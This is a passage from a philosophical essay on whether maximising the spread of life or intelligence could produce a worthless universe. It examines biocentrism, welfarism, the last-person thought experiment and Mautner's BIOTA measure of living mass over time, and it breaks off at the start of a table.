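# Could the spread of life and intelligence leave a worthless universe? The ethics of maximising survival

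## What is being maximised, and what would count as worthless matter

Some people hold that the highest aim anyone can have is to preserve life, or intelligence, and spread it as far through the universe as possible. They come from fields including environmental ethics, space science and speculation about the long-run future of technology, and they disagree about what exactly should survive. Most of their critics worry that achieving this aim completely could still leave nothing worth having.

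Imagine a galaxy, millions of years from now, in which almost all usable matter has become something that copies itself. These replicators repair damage, compete for starlight, adapt to new planets and show no sign of dying out. They are better at surviving than anything in the history of the Earth. But they don't feel or notice anything, and nobody else remains to take pleasure in them. Critics doubt that such a galaxy would contain anything good.

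Much of the argument over cases like this one goes wrong early because people confuse the terms "life", "intelligence", "consciousness" and "feeling". Human beings have all four, so it is easy to treat one as if it implied the others, but elsewhere some occur without the others.

### Life, intelligence, consciousness, sentience

Biologists and philosophers have no agreed definition of life. NASA uses "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Life*, that wording might include viruses and exclude mules, which are sterile. Looser tests, such as processing energy or having structure, do worse because fire passes the first and rock formations pass the second. The chemist Michael Mautner, one of the main advocates of spreading life through space, defines life as a process whose outcome is the self-reproduction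 of complex molecular patterns. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, Mautner (2009) gives moral weight to life based on genes and proteins, so he would count biological life as lost if robots replaced us. Some researchers in artificial life, by contrast, would accept a suitably organised computer program as alive.

The definition of life matters to someone who wants as much life as possible. In *Maximizing life universally*, an online discussion, one participant predicts that a life-maximiser would fill the universe with something simple that meets the definition, perhaps bacteria, and that the exact wording of the goal would determine which kind.

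Intelligence also has many definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists dozens, including the best known, which comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter themselves: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition makes intelligence a matter of degree and breadth, and it does not mention experience. A bacterium is alive but has almost no intelligence. A chess program can beat any human at chess but can do nothing else, so its intelligence is narrow, and it is not alive by NASA's definition or Mautner's.

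A creature or system is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. For example, there is something it is like to smell coffee, but nothing it is like to make red blood cells in one's bone marrow (Jonathan Birch, *The Concept of Sentience*, in *The Edge of Sentience*, 2024). Birch concedes that "what it's like" is hardly a definition, but he keeps it because every richer formula relies on assumptions that some researchers reject. Few people think there is anything it is like to be a chess program or a bacterium.

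Sentience, as Birch uses the term, is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. He calls this feature of an experience its valence. In principle, a creature could be conscious without its experiences having any valence. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, whose work Birch cites, have speculated that the earliest nerve nets produced a raw feeling without content, like static on a television screen. A creature with only this feeling, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, would be conscious but not sentient. Nobody knows whether such a creature ever lived. But a creature cannot be sentient without being conscious, because pleasure and pain are themselves experiences.

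Sentience does not require much intelligence, so a single scale from bacteria up to human beings would be misleading. Birch's definition of sentience requires neither human-level thought nor a self that persists over time, so an animal might suffer badly while understanding nothing about its situation. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also allows a system to be highly intelligent and feel nothing.

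### Probability, length and amount

Even if everyone agreed on what should survive, "maximise its survival" would be ambiguous. It could mean raising the probability that some life exists at a later date, extending how long life lasts, or increasing the amount of life, measured either by the number of organisms or, as Mautner proposes, by living mass summed over the time it exists.

An invented example shows how these aims conflict. A civilisation must choose between two plans. Under the Garden plan, it fills one safe planet with life. Under the Outposts plan, it spends its resources on a risky launch of small colonies, which will last much longer if they become established. If either plan fails, it fails at the start and all life ends.

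| | Garden | Outposts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plan works | 90% | 50% |
| How long life lasts if it works | 2 million years | 10 million years |
| Living mass during that time | 100 million tonnes | 10 million tonnes |
| Chance that life exists one million years from now | 90% | 50% |
| Expected length | 1.8 million years | 5 million years |
| Expected amount | 180 trillion tonne-years | 50 trillion tonne-years |

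"Expected" here means the result if the plan works, multiplied by the chance that it works. Garden scores higher on probability and amount, and Outposts scores higher on length. If the outposts had as much living mass as the garden, their expected amount would rise to 500 trillion tonne-years. Outposts would then score higher on both length and amount, while Garden would still score higher on probability. So any two of the aims can favour different plans.

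The aim of making survival as likely as possible is also incomplete unless it specifies a date. If the date is five million years from now instead of one million, Garden's chance of survival drops to zero, while Outposts' stays at 50%.

Writers on the subject do not always choose a single thing to maximise. Mautner refuses to accept even a small danger to all life, wants to maximise the amount of life, and, when comparing immense short-lived populations with smaller long-lived ones, prefers that life last as long as possible. Each aim is reasonable for someone who values life, but the table shows that a single plan may not achieve all three.

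None of the three aims takes experience into account either. Dormant spores inside a rock would meet the probability aim as fully as a civilisation would. Replacing "life" with "intelligence" changes which objects count, but intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it still doesn't require anyone to feel anything.

### Four outcomes that critics fear

When critics say that such a future could be worthless, they may have any of four outcomes in mind.

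One kind of worthless matter would be lifeless machinery. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes an advanced society with great wealth and structures smarter and more intricate than anything that exists today, but "nobody there to benefit from it". This picture is often summarised as a Disneyland with no children. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. His imagined society would be valueless because none of its machines is conscious and has a welfare that matters.

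Another candidate for worthless matter is life without consciousness, such as a galaxy of bacteria. It may have no more experience than the machinery does, but it is alive. Whether that makes a moral difference is one of the main points on which defenders of life as such and their critics disagree.

A universe of barely conscious beings could mean two things. If the beings have only Birch's static, nothing ever feels good or bad to them. If each feels a faint pleasure, every life contains a little good, and enough of these lives could together contain more good than a smaller population of rich lives. The total view, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, would then rank the barely conscious universe higher. Ben Bramble states the general problem in his encyclopedia entry *Welfarism*: for any world of people with very high well-being, the total view seems to entail that there is a better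 one with vastly more people whose lives are "barely worth living". Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. People who dread a universe of barely conscious beings may therefore be more worried that a respectable theory would rank it above a universe of fewer, richer lives than that it would be worthless.

The last outcome is a universe of lives worse than nothing, meaning lives that contain more bad than good. These need not resemble human misery. Birch notes that some people with sepsis report a feeling of impending doom that has no location in the body, and he speculates that serious injury might feel somewhat like that to a shark. A being with little intelligence could have a very bad life of this sort.

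Some imagined futures fall between these cases. Bostrom's paper also describes a future in which competition selects for workers who do nothing but drab, repetitive, high-intensity labour. He writes that even if these workers were conscious, their world would have far less of what gives life value. He does not settle whether they would be better off never having existed.

### Worthless, bad and wasted

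Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. Money is valuable for what it buys, whereas pleasure, on most accounts, is good in itself, and pain is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a test that G. E. Moore proposed in 1903, which is to imagine that the thing exists entirely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. A universe containing only agony would be bad, while one containing only gravel seems neither good nor bad. A worthless outcome, like the gravel universe, has zero value, and a bad outcome has negative value. Someone who works to bring about a worthless future wastes the effort, but bringing about a bad one is worse than doing nothing.

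People disagree about the galaxy of bacteria when they apply Moore's test to it. Biocentrism is the view that living things have intrinsic value or moral standing whether or not they are sentient. The teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* outline the version defended by the philosopher Paul Taylor, in which every organism has equal inherent worth. Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well or badly the lives in it go for those who live them. Bramble thinks one attraction of welfarism is that it explains the common feeling that nothing would matter without sentient beings. A biocentrist can therefore find value throughout the galaxy, while a welfarist who thinks bacteria have no well-being finds only valueless matter, which is matter in which nothing has intrinsic value, however complex it is.

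An outcome worth zero can still be a great loss compared with what was possible. Suppose that the matter and energy in some region could support lives with a total value of 100, but unconscious replicators use all of it instead. Nobody there suffers, but the outcome is 100 worse than it could have been. Bostrom applies this reasoning to a case where conscious agents with worthwhile pursuits survive in undiminished numbers but their competitors take almost everything else. He calls this a disaster too, because of the "tremendous loss of opportunity".

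Not every welfarist can accept this subtraction. On what Bramble calls narrow welfarism, one world can be better or worse than another only if some of the same individuals exist in both. An empty galaxy and a galaxy of happy strangers have no individuals in common, so neither is better. Wide welfarism drops this condition, so a wide welfarist who adds up total well-being can count the missing lives as a loss. Bramble also reports an intuition against the narrow view, that the actual world is surely better than one in which there were never any sentient beings. Whether an empty universe is bad or merely neutral depends a good deal on which view one holds.

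### Valuing life without having to maximise it

Even if every bacterium has value in itself, as biocentrists hold, it does not follow that anyone should make more bacteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, philosophers commonly agree that intrinsic value creates a prima facie duty (one that holds unless something weightier overrides it) to protect the valuable thing, or at least not to damage it. This is much weaker than a duty to fill space with copies of it. Someone who values an ancient oak for its own sake has a reason not to fell it, but may have no wish to cover the country in oaks. Taylor's biocentrism likewise calls for respect for living things.

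Philip Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, distinguishes honouring a good from promoting it. A person honours respect by treating other people respectfully, and promotes it by bringing about as much respect as possible in the world, whoever shows it. Pettit favours promoting goods, and maximising them rather than settling for a satisfactory level. He argues that if getting more of a good is as easy as getting enough, stopping at enough is irrational.

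To get from "life has value" to "we should fill the galaxy with life", we need at least two more premises. One is that additional life makes the universe better. Pettit, though committed to maximising, rejects the corresponding claim about people. He thinks it more sensible to make existing people happy than to create additional happy people, and that existence is plausibly not a good in itself. A maximiser can therefore consistently choose not to fill the galaxy with life.

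The other premise is that agents must bring about the best outcome they can. Maguire (2016), in *The Value-Based Theory of Reasons*, observes that an account of reasons is not committed to this premise, since what a person has most reason to do may be more than duty requires. Vallentyne (2006), in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, objects that morality also limits the means people may use to promote value. On a view like his, someone could agree that a galaxy full of life would be the best possible outcome and still deny that anyone may dismantle an inhabited planet to build it.

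## Does life without experience have value? The last-person case

Anyone who wants to fill the galaxy with life, whether or not it feels anything, has to believe that unfeeling life is worth something. Philosophers who believe this often start from a story that the New Zealand philosopher Richard Routley, later known as Richard Sylvan, told at a congress in Bulgaria in 1973. In the story, one man has survived the collapse of the world system. Before he dies, he painlessly kills every animal and plant he can reach. Routley thought this was plainly wrong.

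Routley was attacking a principle that he placed at the core of Western ethics: people may do what they like as long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man meets both conditions. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, sets out the original argument in three lines. If the principle is true, the man may kill everything. He may not. So the principle is false. Lamb points out that Routley did not mention intrinsic value in 1973. Other philosophers soon did, and with their addition the argument runs roughly like this:

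1. The last man acts wrongly when he kills everything.
2. He harms no other human being, because there are none and there never will be.
3. He causes no suffering, because the killing is painless.
4. So neither harm to other people nor suffering explains why he acts wrongly.
5. The best remaining explanation is that the things he kills have value for their own sake.
6. So living things have value apart from human interests.

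The fifth step is the weak one, since a better explanation of the man's wrongdoing would defeat it. The conclusion is also too limited to support a defender of unfeeling life. The man kills animals as well as plants, so the case could show that value doesn't depend on human interests without showing that it doesn't depend on experience. The Ethics Centre's *Thought Experiment* (2021) suggests that even Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which takes animal suffering seriously, gives no grounds for condemning a painless killer. But a utilitarian who counts pleasure as well as pain can reply that a deer killed in its sleep loses all the pleasure it would have had. On the total view, that loss makes the outcome worse, and this explanation doesn't require biocentrism.

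### Only plants, only microbes

To test whether life without experience has value, the last-person case has to leave out animals that might have experiences. In the blog post *The Last Man* (2010), only plants, microbes and invertebrates will outlive the last person, who is tempted to destroy the last remaining redwood for fun. Many people still feel that this would be wrong. But some experience may remain even in this version. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) note in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that insects are sentient, so the case has to exclude invertebrates too.

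That leaves a tree that is enormous, ancient, beautiful and the last of its kind. A person could object to felling it on any of those grounds without caring that it is alive. Routley's colleague Stanley Benn in effect tested this in 1974 with works of art. If humanity were certain to perish next Christmas Day, he said, anyone who cared about art would also regret the destruction of some great works along with it. Lamb doubts that many people would. If some do, their objection to felling the redwood may also have little to do with life, because paintings were never alive.

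Now suppose the last person pours bleach into a flask of bacteria. If the bacteria are the only other life anywhere, some people will still feel that something terrible has happened. If the same bacteria are thriving in every puddle, hardly anyone will mind. The flask holds the same number of bacteria in both cases, so people seem to be troubled by the ending of life, or of a kind of life, rather than by the deaths of these particular organisms. This reaction is hard to square with Taylor's view, which gives equal worth to each individual organism and none to species as such. It also fits poorly with wanting as much living matter as possible, since a person could think it matters greatly that life continues without caring how much of it there is.

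A welfarist also has good reason to protect the flask, because bacteria and plants could give rise to new sentient animals over a billion years. To test whether unfeeling life matters for its own sake, we have to assume that nothing sentient will ever descend from it. That assumption probably weakens the judgement about bacteria further.

These are guesses about how people would respond, and better data might not help. Don Mannison, an early critic, asked what Routley could say to someone who didn't share his reaction to the last man. Mannison thought a survey showing that most people answer one way would not establish that their answer is right. His objection applies to most thought experiments in ethics, but it is stronger here because people's reactions weaken as the organisms become simpler.

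### The vandal's character

Some critics accept that the last man acts wrongly but deny that this is because of the trees. According to Attfield (2008), in *The Ethics of the Environment*, John Passmore and Thomas Hill suggested that he falls short of a human ideal and so harms himself. On this view, we recoil from the sort of person who would do such a thing. Attfield reports that others find this unconvincing, since something beyond vandalism must explain why vandalism is wrong. The Ethics Centre compares it to saying that bullying is wrong because it makes the bully a bad person, when surely it is wrong because the victim suffers.

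The comparison with bullying assumes that there is a victim. Suppose the last man enjoys hacking the limbs off lifelike shop dummies. We might well think badly of him, because his tastes would be dangerous in any ordinary setting, but the dummies are worth nothing in themselves. So destroying worthless things can reveal a bad character, and our dislike of the man who fells the redwood doesn't prove that the redwood has value.

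Routley's second example partly meets this reply. Radiation has made a large population sterile, and these last people know that nobody will follow them. They humanely exterminate the wild animals and the fish, farm all the arable land and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They may only be meeting reasonable needs, or keeping busy to avoid brooding on extinction. Routley held that they too behave badly. They are not vandals, so a vandal's character cannot be what is wrong. But as Lamb observes, this example sets the intrinsic value of the forests against their usefulness to the people who cut them down, and it is much less obvious that the intrinsic value should take priority.

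The Ethics Centre describes a cleaner test, by the American philosopher Mary Anne Warren, that involves no wrongdoer. A laboratory virus escapes by accident and kills all human and animal life. In another version it also kills the plants. Warren judges the second outcome worse, and character can't explain the difference because nobody intends either outcome. The possibility that new animals might evolve from the plants could explain it, so the test works only if we rule that out. Anyone who still prefers the planet with plants is making a judgement about outcomes that neither Passmore's reply nor a sentience-based theory explains.

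### Worlds that nobody sees

Seventy years before Routley, G. E. Moore used a similar case against the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick could find nothing that seemed good without some relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He wrote that people call a landscape good because it is beautiful, but that no one would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could contemplate.

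Moore replied that he did think it rational to produce beauty that no one could ever see. He described two worlds that no human being has ever seen or ever could. One contains mountains, rivers, trees, sunsets and stars in the most exquisite proportions, and the other is a single heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would do well to produce it if we had the choice.

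Moore's case helps defenders of life less than it first appears to. The beautiful world would be better than the heap of filth even if it had no value, as long as the filth had negative value. Moore did claim that unseen beauty has some value, but he thought it negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. His case is also about beauty, which doesn't depend on life. A lifeless mountain range would count as beautiful, while a planet coated in bacterial slime might count as filth.

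Moore also changed his mind. By 1912 he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling along with some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience, a view close to Sidgwick's.

The two worlds may persuade people because picturing a sunset means imagining oneself watching it. Readers may then credit the empty world with a pleasure that only they are having. This would also help explain why people sympathise with the redwood but not the bacteria, which offer very little to look at.

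This debunking explanation has some force, but it does not show that unseen worlds are worthless. Every judgement needs a judge, but that does not establish Mannison's further claim that a world without valuers is a world without values. Judgements about limestone need a judge too, and there could still be limestone on a planet with no geologists. The two sides disagree about whether value is like limestone in this respect, and a definition will not settle it. Routley and Routley make this complaint in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* against people who define "value" or "moral" so that human beings must come into it. Ordinary usage of the words imposes no such restriction.

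In a 1982 essay that Attfield reprints, Donald Scherer tried to avoid any appeal to scenery by imagining a planet that people on Earth know nothing about and will never have contact with. He argued that while the planet is lifeless, nothing that happens there has value, because wind and sunlight make no difference to the good of anyone or anything. He allowed, though, that if life could arise there, conditions can already be good for that potential life. He then added organisms that take in substances, excrete, grow, reproduce and die, and renamed the planet Flora. Conditions on Flora can help or hinder these organisms, and Scherer called each one a locus of value, meaning only that its parts must work together for it to keep functioning, not that it strives or feels. Attfield thinks most people would see nothing intrinsically wrong in destroying the lifeless planet but would judge differently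 about Flora, though he grants that not everyone agrees. Bacteria do everything that the organisms on Flora do, so Scherer's reasoning applies to them whether or not anybody finds them appealing.

### A good of one's own

Biocentrists also have arguments that don't rely on reactions to stories. Albert Schweitzer, the theologian and physician, gave their view its most famous name, reverence for life, in the years after the First World War. He argued that each of us finds a will to live in ourselves and the same will in everything alive, and that we owe other living things the reverence we already have for our own lives. On his view, it is good to preserve and promote life and evil to destroy or obstruct it. A person who lived by this would not needlessly tear a leaf from a tree.

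But people feel the will to live that they find in themselves. If a tree feels nothing, it has at most an analogue of that will, and Schweitzer needs a reason to think the analogue matters as much.

Taylor's biocentrism does not require organisms to have a will. According to the lecture notes *Paul Taylor*, he held that all organisms, and only organisms, are goal-directed centres of life, each with a good of its own. A seedling turns towards the light, and we can take its standpoint and judge that shade is bad for it without supposing that it minds. Taylor (1981), in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, offers this view as part of a system of beliefs that makes respect for nature an appropriate attitude, not as a proof that seedlings matter. That attitude in turn supports rules about how to treat living things. Gene Spitler objected that it is a factual mistake to say that organisms pursue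 their own good, and that on Taylor's view killing wildflowers would be as bad as killing people. In reply, Taylor (1983), in *In Defense of Biocentrism*, maintained that the outlook is reasonable.

If Taylor is right that things can go well or badly for an oak, then rain is good for the oak. It is a further claim that the world is better when the oak gets rain, and another that the world is better because the oak exists. A dose of medicine is bad for a tapeworm, but few people would conclude from this that the world is better for having tapeworms in it. A biocentrist can answer that the tapeworm's good does count but the patient's outweighs it. That position is coherent, but it requires the extra premise that whatever has a good of its own deserves moral consideration.

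Even with that premise, Taylor's argument gives no reason to think that additional organisms make the universe better. Leaving a planet barren isn't bad for any organism there, because none exists.

### Survival as the ultimate end

The nature of living things might supply that reason. Aristotle thought that every living thing has an ultimate end, which it realises by being a good specimen of its kind. Some modern philosophers agree, including Philippa Foot, who listed three ends for every organism: development, self-maintenance and reproduction. Ho (2017), in *Survival is the Ultimate End*, accepts that organisms have an end that sets a standard for them, but argues that their only end is survival.

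Ho uses the example of a rabbit called Mrs. Muff. If she grew wings and could find food more quickly, she would be flourishing, although no normal rabbit has wings. So her flourishing cannot consist in being a typical rabbit. We work out what is normal for rabbits by first observing which rabbits do well. Ho also sees no point at which she ought to start declining. If she could keep growing and live for ever, that would be better for her. If we set aside every particular form her life might take, the process by which she sustains herself remains, and Ho calls this process survival.

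Ho's view gives little support to people who want life to fill the universe. He is describing what is good for Mrs. Muff, and he argues that helping others and reproducing are ends for her only where they help her to stay alive. On this view, a bacterium that divides until its descendants cover a planet has done nothing that its ultimate end required. It also doesn't follow that anyone else should help the bacterium to divide.

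Ayn Rand, the novelist and philosopher, made the bolder claim that life is the ultimate value. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, reconstructs her reasoning. Rand defined a value as something one acts to gain or keep. She argued that only living things act for goals, and that they must do so to stay alive. She imagined a robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage or change. It would have nothing to lose, so nothing could be good or bad for it. She concluded that talk of value makes sense only in relation to a life that could go better or worse.

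Rand therefore rejected Moore's beautiful world, since it contains nobody for whom its beauty could be good. For the same reason, her view gives little support to anyone who wants to maximise life across the galaxy. She held that each person's ultimate value is their own life, and she rejected the idea of a value that belongs to the universe and benefits no one in particular.

Moen accepts that life makes values possible, that living consists partly in pursuing values, and that values exist only in relation to living agents. He denies that these claims make life the ultimate value. We must be alive to have anything we value, but staying alive need not be the purpose of having it. Someone who lives for pleasure must stay alive to enjoy any, and may cherish life for that reason, while still treating pleasure as the ultimate aim. Moen also considers the argument that an organism's activities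 are in fact directed at staying alive. He calls this "macrobiology, not normative theory", because it doesn't follow that we ought to do whatever our bodies prompt us to do.

Rand thought that biology was not enough. She held that a person must first choose to live, and that ethics then sets out what that choice requires. Critics have asked whether someone who declines to choose life escapes every moral obligation. Moen examines four attempts to avoid this result and finds that all fail. He proposes keeping life as the standard for reasoning about what to do, and treating happiness as the purpose of valuing anything. On that view, a universe of bacteria would have no ultimate value, since bacteria don't experience happiness.

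### Corkscrews, computers and replicators

The philosopher John Basl agrees with Taylor that plants have a welfare, but still thinks biocentrism is false. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), he builds the strongest version of biocentrism he can and then shows where it leads. Dunnington sets out the steps in a review of the book.

If welfare consists in pleasant experiences or satisfied preferences, a plant cannot have it. Biocentrists must therefore say that some things are good for a being whatever goes on in its mind, or even if it has no mind. They then have to explain what makes something good for a weed. Basl thinks the only workable explanation is that weeds have ends given to them by natural selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. It is for pumping, because hearts exist today as a result of having pumped blood and would still exist if they were silent.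 Weeds likewise exist because their ancestors survived and reproduced, so survival and reproduction are their ends, and weedkiller is bad for them.

But people select things too. They shape a corkscrew to pull corks and design a computer to serve a purpose. If being selected for something is enough to give a weed a welfare, then the corkscrew and the computer have one too. And if having a welfare is enough for moral standing, we have to consider the corkscrew for its own sake. Biocentrists could insist that only natural selection counts, but Basl answers that deliberate design is, if anything, a clearer source of purpose. Under the biocentrists' rule, plants would have no ends if God had designed them.

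Basl avoids this problem by denying that having a welfare gives a thing moral standing. On this view, rust is bad for a corkscrew and weedkiller is bad for a weed, but neither fact gives anyone a reason to act for the sake of the corkscrew or the weed. Basl thus keeps "good for" separate from "good that" for everything that cannot feel.

If plants matter because they have ends, as a biocentrist may argue, then the brilliant machines in Bostrom's society with nobody there to benefit may matter too. That society, meant as the plainest case of a worthless future, may then be full of value although nobody in it feels anything. The biocentrist could not exclude the machines by distinguishing natural from artificial selection, because machines that copy themselves with small variations and compete for materials would undergo natural selection. Someone who ties moral standing to sentience would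 ask only whether the machines feel anything.

Biocentrists can resist in several ways. They can deny that a plant's welfare depends on its having ends, or that its ends come from selection. They can also look for another difference between organisms and artefacts. The most natural candidate is that an organism maintains itself, while a corkscrew depends entirely on its owner. This distinguishes organisms from corkscrews, can openers and today's computers, but not from a machine that gathers its own energy, repairs itself and builds its successors. People who worry about a universe full of unconscious replicators have machines of that sort in mind. Such a machine could break down, so it would differ from Rand's indestructible robot. It might even satisfy her definition of life, "a process of self-sustaining, self-generated action".

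Dunnington adds two more replies. A religious biocentrist could hold that only the things God has chosen for a purpose have a welfare. Or biocentrists could base moral standing on something other than welfare. Regan (1981), in *The Nature and Possibility of an Environmental Ethic*, had already argued that natural objects without consciousness can have value in their own right. A theory of that kind might favour redwoods over robots because redwoods are natural, but it would have to explain why being natural matters so much and why a lifeless mountain would not also qualify.

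Another option is to stipulate, as Mautner does, that only life built on genes and proteins has the special value. This excludes machines. But Taylor's reason for caring about a seedling was that things can go well or badly for it, and the stipulation replaces that reason with the seedling's chemistry.

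## Mautner's proposal to maximise living mass

Unlike Taylor, who cared about the seedling, Mautner values the chemical cycle that runs in every known cell: DNA encodes proteins, and the proteins help to copy the DNA. He calls the view that people should protect this cycle biotic ethics. Panbiotic ethics adds that there should be as much of it as possible, in every habitat that life can reach. Mautner has grown algae and asparagus in extracts of meteorites.

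Mautner values a pattern that organisms and species carry for a while and then pass on, whereas Schweitzer and Taylor wanted people to respect the organisms around them. He would let engineers add new amino acids to proteins and new letters to DNA, as long as organisms still reproduced through genes and proteins. He would also approve of our evolving into another species if it could secure life better. *Seeding the Universe with Life* (Mautner, 2004) sets out his ethics in a hundred short theses. According to one of them, the measure of a human life's value is what it contributes to the human purpose, which is to propagate life.

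### From what organisms do to what people should do

Mautner's main argument, in the 2009 paper, runs roughly like this:

1. If two phenomena are identical in everything we can observe, they are identical in fact.
2. Organisms behave as if they were deliberately pursuing survival and propagation.
3. So survival and propagation are, in effect, the purpose of life.
4. Human beings are living things, so they share this purpose.
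5. So the human purpose is to safeguard life and spread it.
6. So acts that secure life are good, and acts that threaten it are evil.

He calls the first premise observational equivalence. His examples are the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in Einstein's physics, and Alan Turing's test, which judges a machine's intelligence by its behaviour.

Organisms don't fit the premise well, because they and deliberate planners are not identical in everything we can observe. A passenger in a small closed cabin can't tell by experiment whether the cabin is standing on a planet or accelerating through space, but anyone can tell a bacterium from a planner, who has a brain, can describe the plan and may drop it on learning that it won't work. Mautner also grants that the behaviour of organisms "does not imply conscious planning".

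Mautner could give up the comparison with physics and define a thing's effective purpose as the outcome its behaviour regularly leads to. But rivers would then have the purpose of reaching the sea. To exclude rivers, he could require that natural selection shaped the behaviour, which is the basis on which Basl attributes ends to weeds. But Basl went on to argue that ends of this kind give nobody a reason to serve them.

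The fourth step has a different problem. People use contraception, enter monasteries and spend decades on chess. If behaviour reveals purpose, then people have many purposes, some of which get in the way of propagation.

The purpose also changes between the fourth and fifth steps. A fox behaves as if it wanted more foxes, even though this harms rabbits, and a strangler fig spreads by smothering the tree that supports it. No organism behaves as if it were trying to increase living matter in general, so even if we shared the purpose of foxes and figs, that purpose would be to propagate ourselves or our own kind.

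Even if these problems can be fixed and we do have a built-in tendency to spread life, it doesn't follow that we have a duty to do so. We can ask whether a drive in human nature is a good one, and Mautner himself does this with aggression. He writes in the book that it served evolution in the past and can now threaten the future. He has a consistent reason for treating the two drives differently, because aggression endangers life and propagation continues it. But that reason assumes that the continuation of life is what matters, which the argument was supposed to establish. Moen made a similar complaint about arguments that begin with what our bodies prompt us to do.

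*Directed Panspermia* (Centauri Dreams, 2010) questions the premise that the meaning of life is self-propagation. If the premise is true, spreading life outwards fulfils our basic purpose. But there may be more to life, including a responsibility to let it take its own directions wherever it already exists.

Mautner concedes that "all ethics are subjective", though he thinks science can give them rational foundations. The typical biocentrist described in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, by contrast, thinks a universe with life is objectively better than one of dead rock and gas. If ethics is subjective, Mautner's argument is best read as an invitation to people who already love life. They may be moved to learn that they share half their genes with yeast, and may find a purpose in carrying that inheritance to other stars. Someone who cares only about experience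 can accept all the biology and decline the invitation without making a mistake. Yet later in the same paper Mautner calls efforts to secure life "morally imperative", which is hard to reconcile with his view that ethics is subjective.

Mautner has another argument that doesn't require life to have a purpose. Once people can redesign their descendants, they could remove the instinct to survive. Only those who keep pursuing survival deliberately will last, so a life-centred ethics must be passed on for ever. This is plausible, because a species indifferent to its own future is probably less likely to survive. But it is a prediction about which values will still exist in a million years. People who already want life to continue can use it as guidance, but it doesn't establish whether they should want this.

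Mautner also points out how complex cells are, and that the laws of physics only narrowly allow them to exist. But the same laws allow pain and cancer. And if complexity makes a thing valuable, a sufficiently complex robot should be valuable too, which Mautner denies.

### Measuring life in kilogram-years

Mautner calls his measure of life, living mass summed over time, BIOTA, short for Biomass Integrated Over Times Available. If B(t) is the total living mass at time t, then

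BIOTA = ∫ B(t) dt

where the integral runs over the whole period in which life can exist. The result is in kilogram-years. Mautner (2005), in *Life in the Cosmological Future*, gives the example of a 50-kilogram person who lives for 100 years and so contributes 5,000 kilogram-years. A five-tonne elephant contributes as much in a single year.

For the Solar System, Mautner starts with about 10²² kilograms of carbon-rich asteroids (a 1 followed by 22 zeros). He takes nitrogen to be the nutrient that runs out first. A kilogram of this rock contains about one gram of nitrogen, and a kilogram of average living matter, including its water, needs about 17 grams. So each kilogram of rock yields about 60 grams of life, and the asteroids together yield 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms. If all of it lasts for the Sun's remaining 5 × 10⁹ years, the BIOTA is 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years. For comparison, he puts the total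 for life on Earth over the last billion years at around 10²⁴ kilogram-years in *Astroecology, cosmo-ecology, and the future of life* (2014).

The asteroid figure depends on people extracting all the nitrogen and on nothing ever leaking into space or getting locked up in rock. If 0.01% of living matter disappears each year, a kilogram contributes only 10,000 kilogram-years before it has all gone, and the asteroids' total falls by a factor of 500,000, to 6 × 10²⁴. In the 2014 paper, Mautner considers a more cautious case, with only nutrients that dissolve in water and a loss of 1% a year for a billion years. The asteroids would then support ten million people at a time, and their BIOTA would be 10²⁰ kilogram-years, a ten-thousandth of his estimate for the Earth.

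Mautner's figure for the galaxy is a theoretical upper limit. The galaxy contains about 10⁴¹ kilograms of ordinary matter. Suppose people gradually turn all of it into living matter, and then turn living matter into energy to keep the rest alive. A steady 3 × 10¹¹ kilograms of life, perhaps in the form of ten billion human beings, could then last for 10³⁷ years, by which time protons will have decayed, according to the cosmological forecast he uses. That gives 3 × 10⁴⁸ kilogram-years. Multiplying by a hundred billion galaxies gives 3 × 10⁵⁹ for the universe.

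### What scores highest

Mautner doesn't work out which forms of life would score highest, but this is fairly easy to do from his equations and data. The arithmetic in the rest of this part uses his figures to make comparisons that he doesn't make himself.

Begin with energy. Converting a mass M entirely into energy releases Mc², where c is the speed of light. If each kilogram of life needs power p, then living mass B(t) uses energy at the rate p × B(t). Over all time it uses p multiplied by the integral of B(t), which is p × BIOTA. It can't use more energy than there is, so:

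BIOTA ≤ Mc²/p

The formula does not depend on when the life exists. One kilogram of matter, converted completely to energy, can sustain one kilogram of life at 100 watts per kilogram for about 28.5 million years, or a million kilograms for 28.5 years, and the score is the same. Mautner's galactic figure implies a p of about 95 watts per kilogram, which is the energy of 10⁴¹ kilograms of matter spread over 10³⁷ years and 3 × 10¹¹ kilograms of life. He says in the 2005 paper that he assumed 100.

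Mautner describes two ways of reaching the galactic total. In one, all the matter becomes living matter at once and is gradually used up, with the last human being dying after 2.6 billion years and the last microbe after 3.7 billion. In the other, the small steady population lasts for 10³⁷ years. He notes that the totals are the same and says we may wish life to exist for as long as time allows. Many people would agree, but BIOTA gives no reason to choose the longer future, so his preference for it must be a separate aim.

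The only ways to raise the limit are to find more matter or to lower p. The table shows the galaxy's score for different values of p. The first four values come from the 2005 paper, and the last is invented.

| Power needed per kilogram | Kind of life | Highest possible BIOTA for the galaxy |
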